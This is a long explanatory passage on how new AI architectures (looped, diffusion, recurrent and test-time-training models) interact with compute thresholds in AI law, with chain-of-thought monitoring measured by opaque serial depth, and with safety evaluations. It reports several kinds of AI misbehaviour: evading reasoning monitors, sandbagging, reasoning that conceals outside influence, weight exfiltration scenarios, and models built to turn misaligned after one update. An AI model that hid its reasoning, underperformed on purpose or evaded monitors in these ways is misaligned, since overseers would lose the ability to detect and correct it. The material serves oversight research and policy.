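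The AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this category when its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher compute threshold. It defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

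New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition closely follows California's, with the same thresholds for a frontier model (10²⁶ operations) and for a large developer's revenue. The version the legislature first passed also required more than $100 million in computing costs, so a cheaper training method could have kept a model outside the definition even more easily.

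All these thresholds are set in training compute, so a much more efficient design could fall below them without being less capable. Suppose an ordinary transformer takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a new design reaches the same capabilities with a tenth of that, 2 × 10²⁵. The transformer would count as a frontier model in California and New York, but the new model would not, because it uses only a fifth of the compute at which those states' laws begin to apply. The two developers would have different duties under those laws, even though their models are equally capable and perhaps equally dangerous. Their duties in the European Union would be similar, because its presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and covers both models.

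More generally, if the old design needs *C* operations and the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of *g*, the new model stays at or below a line *T* when

$$\frac{C}{g} \le T, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad g \ge \frac{C}{T}$$

The model in the example would need a gain of 2 to avoid the American thresholds and a gain of 20 to avoid the European one. The looped models in *SMELT* had gains of 1.07 to 1.22, which would reduce its compute from 2 × 10²⁶ only to between 1.6 and 1.9 × 10²⁶. The hybrid that matched Olmo 3's score on one exam did so with 49% fewer tokens. If that saving held for every ability and at a vastly larger scale, it would reduce the example's compute to about 1.02 × 10²⁶, just above the American thresholds. No alternative in the controlled experiments came near the example's tenfold gain. Better data and training methods also reduce the compute needed, so the thresholds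 can become outdated without any change of architecture.

The largest developers would probably use as much compute as before to train a stronger model with the new design, rather than stop at 2 × 10²⁵, and the American laws would still cover that model. The gap matters more for smaller companies that use the design a year or two later to match the leaders' earlier models. Some of them would also fall below the $500 million revenue threshold.

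Looping by itself does not help a developer avoid these laws, because the statutes count every operation, including those that reuse the same weights. A limit based on the number of parameters would have missed most of a looped model's computation. The law is less clear about models that keep learning after release. California counts changes that the developer applies to a model, but its definition does not clearly cover changes that the model makes to its own weights while customers use it.

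The EU has more ways than California to respond to an efficient design. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even below 10²⁵ FLOP, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Act also lets it change the threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions each year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Until it does, a developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has no duties as a frontier developer under SB 53, however capable those models are.

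## How much reasoning an architecture can do without writing it down

The compute thresholds in these laws count all operations equally, whether they produce reasoning that people can read or vectors that nobody can. The difference matters greatly for supervising the finished model, because developers now use a second AI system, called a monitor, to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the important reasoning appears in the text, and the structure of the standard transformer gives reason to expect that it will.

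### Why long reasoning had to pass through text

Within a transformer's forward pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, so a chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must pass through the text at some point. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, bases its case for monitoring largely on this fact.

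Korbak and colleagues separate a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. A model needs to write out its reasoning when a task takes more steps than it can do in one forward pass. It may also do so on easier tasks, but further training could remove that tendency. An agent trying to secretly copy its own weights to an outside server would have to work out what the monitors watch, choose a moment and prepare an innocent explanation. Korbak and colleagues think severe risks of this kind probably require extended reasoning. They accept that some dangerous actions don't. For example, an agent that already controls a database could delete it with a single command.

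Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not understand it, since the model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues argue that models mostly avoid this because pretraining on human writing taught them to use words much as people do. Models that exploit a flaw in their training tasks have often said so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Nobody knows how much of this openness depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on habits learned from human writing.

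The paper warned that models with new architectures, such as COCONUT and the looped model of Geiping and colleagues, might not have to put any of their reasoning into words. It recommended that developers consider this before adopting a new design and record their decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that a safety case based on reading a model's reasoning requires the most advanced AIs to "keep looking like LLMs", which here means having a readable chain of thought. A looped or latent-reasoning model could fail this condition even if people still called it an LLM.

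### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a poor measure of how much reasoning a model can do between words, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead treat the model's whole run, from prompt to final answer, as one circuit of simple operations, and mark the points where a person can read what passes through. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest path through the circuit that avoids all those points.

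Addition shows how depth is counted. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds, one to add two pairs and one to add the results. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. Most of a transformer's work is sums like these, done in parallel, so a wider network does far more work with only slightly more depth. By this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and at most 11,662 for the version with 27 billion parameters. The upper bound is only 2.6 times as high for the larger model, which has about 27 times as many parameters.

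The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a stricter rule for this in Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A point counts only if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining on material that people understand, such as prose, code or images, gave the outputs their original meaning.
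- The model cannot send anything outside that vocabulary, such as a vector or a newly invented token.
- The developer has not altered the model so that it reads the text as some other kind of data. This excludes a system that turns its internal vectors into paragraphs and then turns the paragraphs back into vectors.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* (the number of entries in each token's vector) and a context of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

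$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Three of the four width terms come from sums over *d* numbers. The fourth comes from the feedforward network, whose middle layer is typically four times as wide, which adds two rounds. Comparing a query with a key means summing about 128 products, which takes seven rounds, and other operations take about eight. The 17 is the sum of these two, seven and eight rounds.

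A hypothetical transformer has 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of 1,048,576 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 14 and 20, so each layer contributes 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93, and the total is 9,300. Doubling the context adds 100 to the total, or about 1%, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

Writing a longer chain of thought doesn't raise the count, because each token is a readable point where the count restarts. Developers have mostly made models reason for longer by having them write more, without making them much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found little growth in depth in recent years among models with downloadable weights, except in the recent Kimi K3. None of those that reason in text had a count above 17,000.

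### Where the alternative designs fall

Running the whole hypothetical network twice before each token doubles its depth to 18,600, which is deeper than any of those downloadable models. Feeding its top-layer vector back in for 1,000 latent steps, as a scaled-up COCONUT would, gives a depth of 9.3 million. The table applies the same rules to other designs, counting 9,300 for each run of the network.

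| Design | Longest stretch without a readable point | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, any length of written reasoning | One run | 9,300 |
| LLaDA-style diffusion, 50 steps | One run, since only tokens and blanks pass between steps | 9,300 |
| Looped transformer, two full loops | Two runs | 18,600 |
| DiffusionGemma-style diffusion, 50 steps | 50 runs, linked by vectors | 465,000 |
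| COCONUT, 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 runs | 9.3 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 10,000 tokens | 10,000 runs, linked by vectors | 93 million |

The full-bandwidth transformer has the greatest depth in the table even though it writes every token, because the measure follows the longest path, which in this architecture runs through the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted any tokens that a diffusion model produces as readable, so they did not separate the two kinds of text diffusion.

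It is harder to determine how much unwritten reasoning recurrent layers allow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a recurrent state passes from token to token without becoming text, so the longest path can have as many steps as the text has tokens, or about a million for a network with nonlinear updates and a million tokens of context. But the formal measure uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same result, and the linear updates in Mamba and DeltaNet can be merged in rounds, which shortens the path. Sheffield and colleagues therefore give Mamba only a moderate increase over a comparable transformer, and DeltaNet a somewhat larger one. They consider the added depth of Kimi K3, which uses a form of DeltaNet, somewhat concerning. Nobody knows a general way to shorten the chain of updates in a nonlinear recurrent network, which is why these networks are the most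 expressive in a single pass and also have the most room for hidden reasoning.

A small engineering choice can also greatly increase a looped model's opaque depth. When later loops overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones to save memory, as they can in the model of Geiping and colleagues, the first loop at the next token reads what a late loop produced. Results can then pass from late loops to early ones without being written as text. According to Sheffield and colleagues, depth in this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A company could therefore truthfully report a low number of loops for a model with very high opaque depth.

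Test-time training also raises depth, because the changed weights carry information from one part of an answer to the next in a form nobody can read. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that counting it this way is debatable. They are more worried about versions in which the developer trains the model to make useful updates, since that training rewards storing hidden results in the weights. They do not count weight changes made between jobs, so retraining a model every night on the day's work would not change its measured depth.

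### What the measure leaves out

Both groups present depth as a proxy, because it measures how long a hidden chain of steps could be, and a model may use a shorter one. For example, Huginn, the looped model of Geiping and colleagues, showed little sign of a hidden chain in its arithmetic. The published values are also upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is impractical. For Gemma 3, the software that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released to automate the count gave figures about 28% higher than their hand calculations.

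The measure can also rise for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth per layer because it runs a long sequence of calculations that do very little work. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

The opposite error, counting unreadable reasoning as readable, is more serious for safety. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, every token would still count as readable under Redwood's rule. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this so that a company could calculate depth before training, when it can still choose another design. A model such as LLaDA also has low depth under the rule, although they expect its drafts to be harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning because each step can revise text anywhere in the passage. One remedy they discuss is limiting how much text a model may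 produce per pass. They think a sentence at a time would be fine but 10,000 tokens would be worrying.

Doubling a transformer's depth could greatly extend one kind of hidden reasoning and only modestly extend another. In the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal, every four extra layers double the number of cup swaps that a transformer can track in one pass, so going from 100 layers to 200 would multiply that number by 2²⁵, or about 33 million. For a problem in which each step must wait for the one before, the same change would only double the number of steps the model can complete. Finding out which effect applies to trained models requires testing what they actually do without writing out their reasoning.

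### What models can do without reasoning text

The most direct test is to give a model problems that take people different amounts of time, without letting it write any reasoning. Researchers then estimate the model's time horizon, which is the human working time for tasks it completes successfully half the time. *Think Fast* (2026) by Gould, Ward and others, cited by Sheffield and colleagues, estimates these horizons for frontier models. Time horizons complement depth as a measure because they reflect training and data as well as design. They are also in human working time, so a policymaker can compare a model's hidden ability with the time needed to plan something harmful.

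A model tested without a chain of thought can still write its working in code comments, tool calls or a long answer, and the next pass can read that text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes tasks that call for an immediate number. Astra's score of 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning switched off is not a strict test of unwritten reasoning, because each game takes many turns and the model can use the record of earlier turns to choose its next action.

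The system card reports that Astra could do far more without reasoning text than earlier models. Tests it cites from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the time horizon without a chain of thought may have risen about tenfold.

Even a precise horizon would not measure the length of a model's hidden reasoning. People do arithmetic one step at a time, while a network can do much of it in parallel or recall the answer from training, so a problem that takes a person half an hour may need only a short chain of steps inside the model. The estimate also becomes unreliable when a model solves nearly all the available tasks, because the researchers then have to guess how quickly its success rate would fall on longer ones. The tenfold rise is good evidence of a large increase in what models can do without written reasoning, but weak evidence about how they do it.

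### The dispute over Astra's depth

Pachocki replied to the alarm over Astra by saying that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Opaque serial depth helps to interpret this reply. If GPT-4 had an opaque serial depth of 9,300, like the hypothetical network, Astra's would be at most 18,600, far below the millions that latent reasoning could reach. On this account, Astra could not carry out a long hidden chain of thought like a scaled-up COCONUT's, so the worst fear about it was wrong.

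Outsiders cannot check the claim, and even if it is true, the increase in depth could be large. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, and possibly somewhat shallower, as developers made models more capable through longer written reasoning. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They estimate that even a doubling would match years of growth in the depth of ordinary transformers.

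A defender of looping can reply that only depth matters, however a developer achieves it. A network that runs 60 layers twice takes as many steps per token as one with 120 separate layers, and both score the same on the measure. The looped network also has fewer distinct weights, so it has no obvious extra capacity for concealment. On this view, two passes through 60 layers should cause no more alarm than 120 ordinary layers would.

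That argument is sound for two models of equal depth, but it is weaker as a prediction of what developers will do next. Adding ordinary layers means storing and training more weights, while adding loops means changing one setting. Some looped models work with more loops than they usually had in training, so an operator might increase depth after release. In controlled experiments, Prairie and colleagues found that the gains level off near the number of loops used in training, which suggests a practical limit. But competition might give companies a reason to train with more loops.

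### What Astra's monitoring results show

OpenAI tested how well a monitor could work out what Astra had done from its reasoning alone, from its actions alone, or from both. The monitor scores well only if it both catches misbehaviour and avoids false alarms. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from reasoning alone for most chain-of-thought lengths, and generally from reasoning and actions together. It was easier to monitor from actions alone.

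Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or nothing, leaving out the evidence the monitor needed. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when both models wrote longer chains of thought of similar length. In two others, one involving destructive actions and one involving a patient's opinion in a health question, Astra remained harder to monitor. In some of the health cases, an outside opinion influenced its answer, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

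Astra also had much more control over its reasoning text. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while thinking, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. This is a warning sign because a model that can control how its reasoning looks might be able to hide an intention in it.

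In adversarial tests, Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at escaping monitors that saw only its reasoning, but it almost never escaped a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. OpenAI's production monitoring caught less, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering its highest alert level. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. Evasion may therefore be limited mostly to tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought, but that set of tasks has grown.

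OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less, so some of the improvement could come from poorer visibility. Astra also did better on tests that judged actions, such as whether the model respected a warning, so poorer visibility is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

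These results don't show that looping made Astra harder to monitor, because Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also differ in their data and training. A model that predicts text better may solve more problems in one pass, whatever its design, and so need fewer written steps. Control over reasoning had also risen from 1.7% to 16.1% before Astra. It rose further in Astra during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI says had not happened in earlier models.

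OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the increase in control, but that statement does not cover the whole decline in monitorability. The company also found that control rises with the ability to work without reasoning text, and its later study concluded that some architectural changes improve that ability. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to train two models with different numbers of loops on the same data, to about the same loss, and then give both the same reinforcement learning.

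### Proposals for disclosure

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to regularly publish the rough range of opaque depth across their models, which an outside organisation would verify. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. Redwood wants prototypes included because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built its main product on it.

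Companies would also share tests of whether their models can reason or communicate without revealing it in text, and let outside experts see the full results and run their own tests. One possible test would compare a new model's ability when it doesn't write out its reasoning to its overall ability. If its ability without written reasoning had risen much faster than expected from past models, the new design or training method would probably deserve closer study. This comparison could detect a problem even if the company kept the design secret.

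The third request is that companies publish a policy on architecture. Each company would say which designs it thinks could greatly increase hidden reasoning, what evidence would persuade it that such a design could still be monitored for safety, and how it would weigh monitorability against performance. Korbak and colleagues had already asked developers to consider these questions, but left developers to decide case by case.

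Redwood Research concedes that disclosure would reveal some intellectual property. It suggests that verifiers could rely on employee interviews and a whistleblower channel without seeing the design, and that companies could report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. A competitor who could guess a model's width could still use that multiple to estimate how many layers each token passes through, because depth is nearly proportional to the number of layers. Rough figures for a group of models would reveal less, but would make it harder to tell which change had caused a problem.

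Another objection is that a firm commitment to preserve today's chain of thought could, as Korbak and colleagues warn, rule out better safety methods, such as training a model's reasoning directly to be safer. Redwood's proposal mostly avoids this problem because it would have companies disclose and explain their choices without banning any design. But it may be too weak, since a company could publish a policy that allows large increases in depth and then follow it.

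Competition makes it harder for companies to give up loops, but the measured compute savings from loops are modest so far. In the *SMELT* comparison, an ordinary model needed at most about 22% more training compute to match a looped one. A design that offered a tenfold saving would be much harder to give up, so companies would find it easier to agree on limits before anyone discovers one.

OpenAI has offered part of what these proposals ask for. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is the kind of depth multiple Redwood wants, but GPT-4's design is also secret. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI also promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring for the new model on the day news of its architecture broke. In the system card, OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI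 does not specify the limit there.

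## Whether safety evaluations carry over to a new architecture

Before releasing a model, developers test far more than its written reasoning. In most tests, someone gives the model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, through its ordinary interface and scores the result. The same task works for a hybrid, a looped model or a diffusion model, and the tester doesn't need to know how the model works inside. But concluding from a score that a model is safe also requires assumptions about the model, and a new architecture can make some of them false.

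### From a score to a safety claim

In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Julian Schulz describes four ways a developer can argue that a model is safe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that supervision would prevent it from causing one, or that there is good evidence it would choose not to. The developer can also rely on the judgment of another AI system it trusts. Schulz says developers have mostly relied on inability so far.

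Suppose a model solves 5 of 100 hacking tasks. To conclude that it can't break into a bank, the developer has to assume that the test drew out the model's full ability and that customers will use the same model. If the developer also checks the model's internal vectors for signs that it failed on purpose, the developer has to assume that its tools can read those vectors. To expect the next model to be harmless too, the developer has to assume that past trends and past safety training still apply.

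Such assumptions can be weak even when the architecture stays the same. Google DeepMind argued that its models were unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument assumed that AI systems working inside the company would be overseen at least as effectively as human employees. The reviewers found that DeepMind had asserted this without demonstrating it.

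One could reply that tests of dangerous capabilities are already independent of architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra supports this view. The company classifies Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That description doesn't depend on attention or loops, and the overview doesn't mention Astra's architecture.

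The reply is right about successes, since a model that breaks into a protected system has shown that it can, whatever its design. But a failure shows inability only if the tester gave the model the best conditions for success, and those conditions can depend on the design. Developers who argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities rely mostly on its failures, so capability tests depend most on architecture when they are used for this purpose.

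### Whether the test drew out the model's full ability

Testers already have to choose how long a model may reason, which tools it gets and how many attempts it can make. They would also have to choose the number of loops for a looped model, and the number of steps a text diffusion model takes to refine a passage.

*Rotate the Loop* (Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of loops on a version of the five-cup game. The researchers trained small looped models to combine 128 rearrangements of five objects, using a random number of loops up to 32. Models with Parcae's kind of connection between loops got the final arrangement right 54% of the time with 16 loops, 69% with 32, and 77% with 48, more than they used in training. The weights were the same at all three settings. Accuracy for the best version of the researchers' own design rose from 81% to 93%.

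A tester who ran these models with only 16 loops, or even with the most used in training, would have underestimated them. The task is artificial, though, and the scores varied considerably between training runs. In language models, Prairie and colleagues found that extra loops stopped helping near the average number used in training. A tester should therefore keep raising the number of loops until the score levels off.

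The diffusion model DiffusionGemma can take up to 48 steps to refine a passage, but according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, it usually stops after 12 to 16 because its predictions have settled. A tester who leaves automatic stopping on therefore usually gives the model a quarter to a third of the computation that an attacker could make it use. The extra steps may not make the model more capable, but the tester has to check whether they do.

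The harness can matter even more than these settings. Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another. If the games had measured a dangerous ability and OpenAI had set its limit at 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model stayed under the limit.

This difference shows how sensitive the test was to the harness. It shows nothing about architecture, because both runs used the same network.

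A harness can still favour one design over another. Most harnesses save text between requests. A recurrent model can rebuild its state by rereading that text, but a model that reasons in vectors, as COCONUT does, would lose any intermediate result it had not written out as text. A low score might then reflect the harness, and a user who saved the vectors could get much better results.

Testers who forbid all text before the answer may underestimate what a model can do without written reasoning. Schulz cites experiments in which models did better when they could produce meaningless filler tokens first, probably because each token allowed more computation. A looped model may need both filler tokens and extra loops to reach its best performance.

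A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without being detected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra does this on its own. But they make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, particularly if a new design lets the model decide to underperform without writing anything down.

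### Whether the tested model is the deployed model

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it works. In the version by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model continues to learn to predict the next token from the text that a user gives it. It processes the text in batches of *b* tokens and updates its weights *W* after each one:

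$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch}} \nabla \ell_t(W_{\text{old}})$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss on one token and *η* is the step size. Tandon and colleagues used batches of about 1,000 tokens and updated only the feedforward networks in the last quarter of the layers. Each updated layer also has a second feedforward network that never changes, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates, and the model also learns from its own output once it has written enough to fill a batch.

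A safety test made of short questions would miss how the model behaves after it updates its weights, because no update happens when the question and answer together take fewer than about 1,000 tokens. Longer tests can solve much of the problem when the software restores the original weights after each task. The starting weights and the update rule are then the same for everyone, so a tester can treat them as one fixed system. Other versions need different tests. For example, the method in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the user's prompt to change the weights before the model begins its answer.

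Restoring the weights does not help when an operator wants the model to keep what it learns. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on expert interviews, warns that architectural changes to memory and learning could undermine oversight. Current systems store memories and communicate with other systems in text, so an auditor can search an agent's notes for a stolen password or a plan to avoid a restriction. If the agent stored the same information in its weights, the auditor would have nothing comparable to read.

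Learned memory also weakens tests of behaviour. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no test of a model's inputs and outputs can guarantee how it will behave after its weights change. Two networks can give identical answers to every question and still behave differently after the same training step.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. One copy has weights of 1 and 1, and the other has weights of 10 and 0.1, so both return their input unchanged. Suppose both copies take one training step towards an output of 0.9 for an input of 1, with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. In the first copy, both weights move to 0.99, and the output falls to about 0.98. In the second, the weights move to 9.999 and 0, and the output falls to 0. Testing the copies'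 outputs before the update could not have revealed this difference, because the outputs were the same for every input.

Bakman and colleagues showed that a large network can use the same freedom to hide forbidden answers, and that larger networks can hide more of them. They also demonstrated this by training language models to behave well at first and misbehave after a single update on harmless, unrelated data. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), then became severely misaligned after the update.

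The researchers deliberately made these models fragile, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a similar result. Evidence from ordinary models is less dramatic but still worrying. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes that further training can degrade safety behaviour even when the new data are benign. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage can build up as developers adapt a model to one field after another, and that existing defences deal with only one adaptation at a time.

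How often an operator should retest depends on whether the damage builds up gradually. If it does, weekly tests might catch it early. But *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites research in which safety collapsed abruptly once the weights moved outside a certain region. In that case, a model could pass a test one day and fail it the next, after an update no larger than the previous ones.

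Repeated testing is manageable if all customers share one model that learns overnight, because the operator can test each new version before releasing it. It is much harder if each customer has a separate copy. To be 95% confident that fewer than one copy in 1,000 had become unsafe, an operator would have to test about 3,000 randomly chosen copies and find no failures. The result would be out of date as soon as the copies learned something new.

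An operator could reduce this work by limiting how much the weights can change, saving earlier versions and running a short set of safety tests before accepting each update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) pursues formal guarantees about updates, which could replace some of the testing. But a guarantee covers only the property that someone has defined, and "will not deceive its user" is much harder to define than a score on a fixed set of questions.

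### Whether tools for reading internal states still work

Developers also examine models' internal workings, partly because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Many of their tools rely on a vector at a given layer having a fairly stable meaning and a predictable influence on the output. Loops and recurrent states could change both.

In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose found that most of the transformer methods they tried also worked on the recurrent designs Mamba and RWKV. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* cites a later study that used activation patching to identify a known grammatical mechanism in Mamba. Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run into another to see what changes. These studies show that such methods can carry over to recurrent models, but not that they would catch deception in a large hybrid.

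Looped models have had a more detailed test with the Jacobian lens, a tool that Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It translates a vector from the middle of a network into words that the vector tends to make the model produce. To build one, researchers measure how small changes to the vector *h* at layer *v* would affect the vector at a later layer *t*, and average the result over many prompts:

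$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

To apply the Jacobian lens, researchers multiply a new vector from layer *v* by the lens's matrix and convert the result into scores for tokens, as the model does at its last layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that each measurement describes only small changes around one point, and that the lens then averages over prompts and positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens works mainly on single tokens and is most informative in the intermediate layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

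In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the lens to Ouro, Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 separate layers. They treated each repetition of a layer as a distinct layer, so Ouro's 48 layers, looped four times, became 192. They then fitted lenses using 1,000 short passages.

The usual method, which measures each layer's effect on the final one, misleadingly suggested that nothing was happening in Ouro's first three loops, where the lens showed only punctuation. Wang and Reid then fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop and gave the model a question about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The new lenses picked up words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and, by the second, "Italy", which appears nowhere in the question.

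Ouro's training probably explains this, because it rewarded the model for having a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop turns its results into something close to a token prediction, and the next loop encodes them again differently. Huginn had no such training, and its content stayed readable through all 16 loops. But each lens worked only within about two loops of the point it was fitted to, so Wang and Reid needed several lenses to cover the whole run.

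Looping also made it harder to test what a concept was doing. When Wang and Reid removed one relevant concept from Ouro's second loop, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct, because later loops rebuilt it. A tester could easily have concluded that the concept was irrelevant. But removing it from all the remaining loops left only 71% of the answers correct. When the researchers removed ten directions instead of one from the second loop, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct.

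In all three models, the lens detects content that influences the next token, so it can miss content that the model will use only later. This matters for safety because the lens might not detect an agent's plan to disable a monitor tomorrow while the agent is formatting a spreadsheet today. The study also covers only one trained model of each design, and these models differ in size and training as well as in looping. It shows that the lens can work on looped models after researchers adapt and check it, but a new looped model might need different changes.

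Those changes may not take much work. Wang and Reid fitted lenses to different loops of Huginn and found them almost identical after accounting for each lens's distance from its target, so a lens fitted to one loop could be used for the others. The lenses matched less closely in Ouro.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a vector from a chosen layer and writes a description of it. The other, which has only the layers up to that point, reads the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the vector. After training, the reconstructions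 captured 60% to 80% of the variation between vectors.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The descriptions also include false details. For instance, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", turned the difference into a vector and added it to the model's own vector. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

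Because the method uses copies of the model, an auditor has to train a new pair for each new design. With a looped model, the auditor also has to choose which loop to read. The same layer may hold "boots" in one loop and "Italy" in the next, so a description system trained on one loop might describe another badly. The method would need a larger change for a world model that produces no text, since a copy of that model could not write the description.

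DiffusionGemma is the most reassuring case. Its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the vectors that pass between its steps count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. To test which figure was more appropriate, researchers at Google DeepMind reduced each vector to its eight most probable tokens, or to only those with a probability above 3%. Either way, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests.

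The researchers then checked whether those tokens made sense. In answers to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the tokens above the 3% threshold matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position. So most of the information the model needed seems to be guesses about its own text. A monitor that read full responses also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought.

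But the final text can leave out an important step. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence and replace every 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it, so only someone who looked at the intermediate drafts could see how it got the answer. The researchers also warn that their results depend on DiffusionGemma's design, which pushes the vectors towards the meanings of known tokens. Another design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to read.

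### Whether safety training and forecasts still hold

Training that teaches one design to refuse harmful requests may work differently on another. *SafeAnchor* cites a study finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. That can be enough for a model that writes from left to right, since an answer that begins with a refusal will usually continue as one. A diffusion model can write the middle of an answer before the beginning. When DiffusionGemma writes code, for example, it often settles the main logic before the variables that come earlier in the program. Learning to open with a refusal might therefore protect it less, though this hypothesis still needs to be tested.

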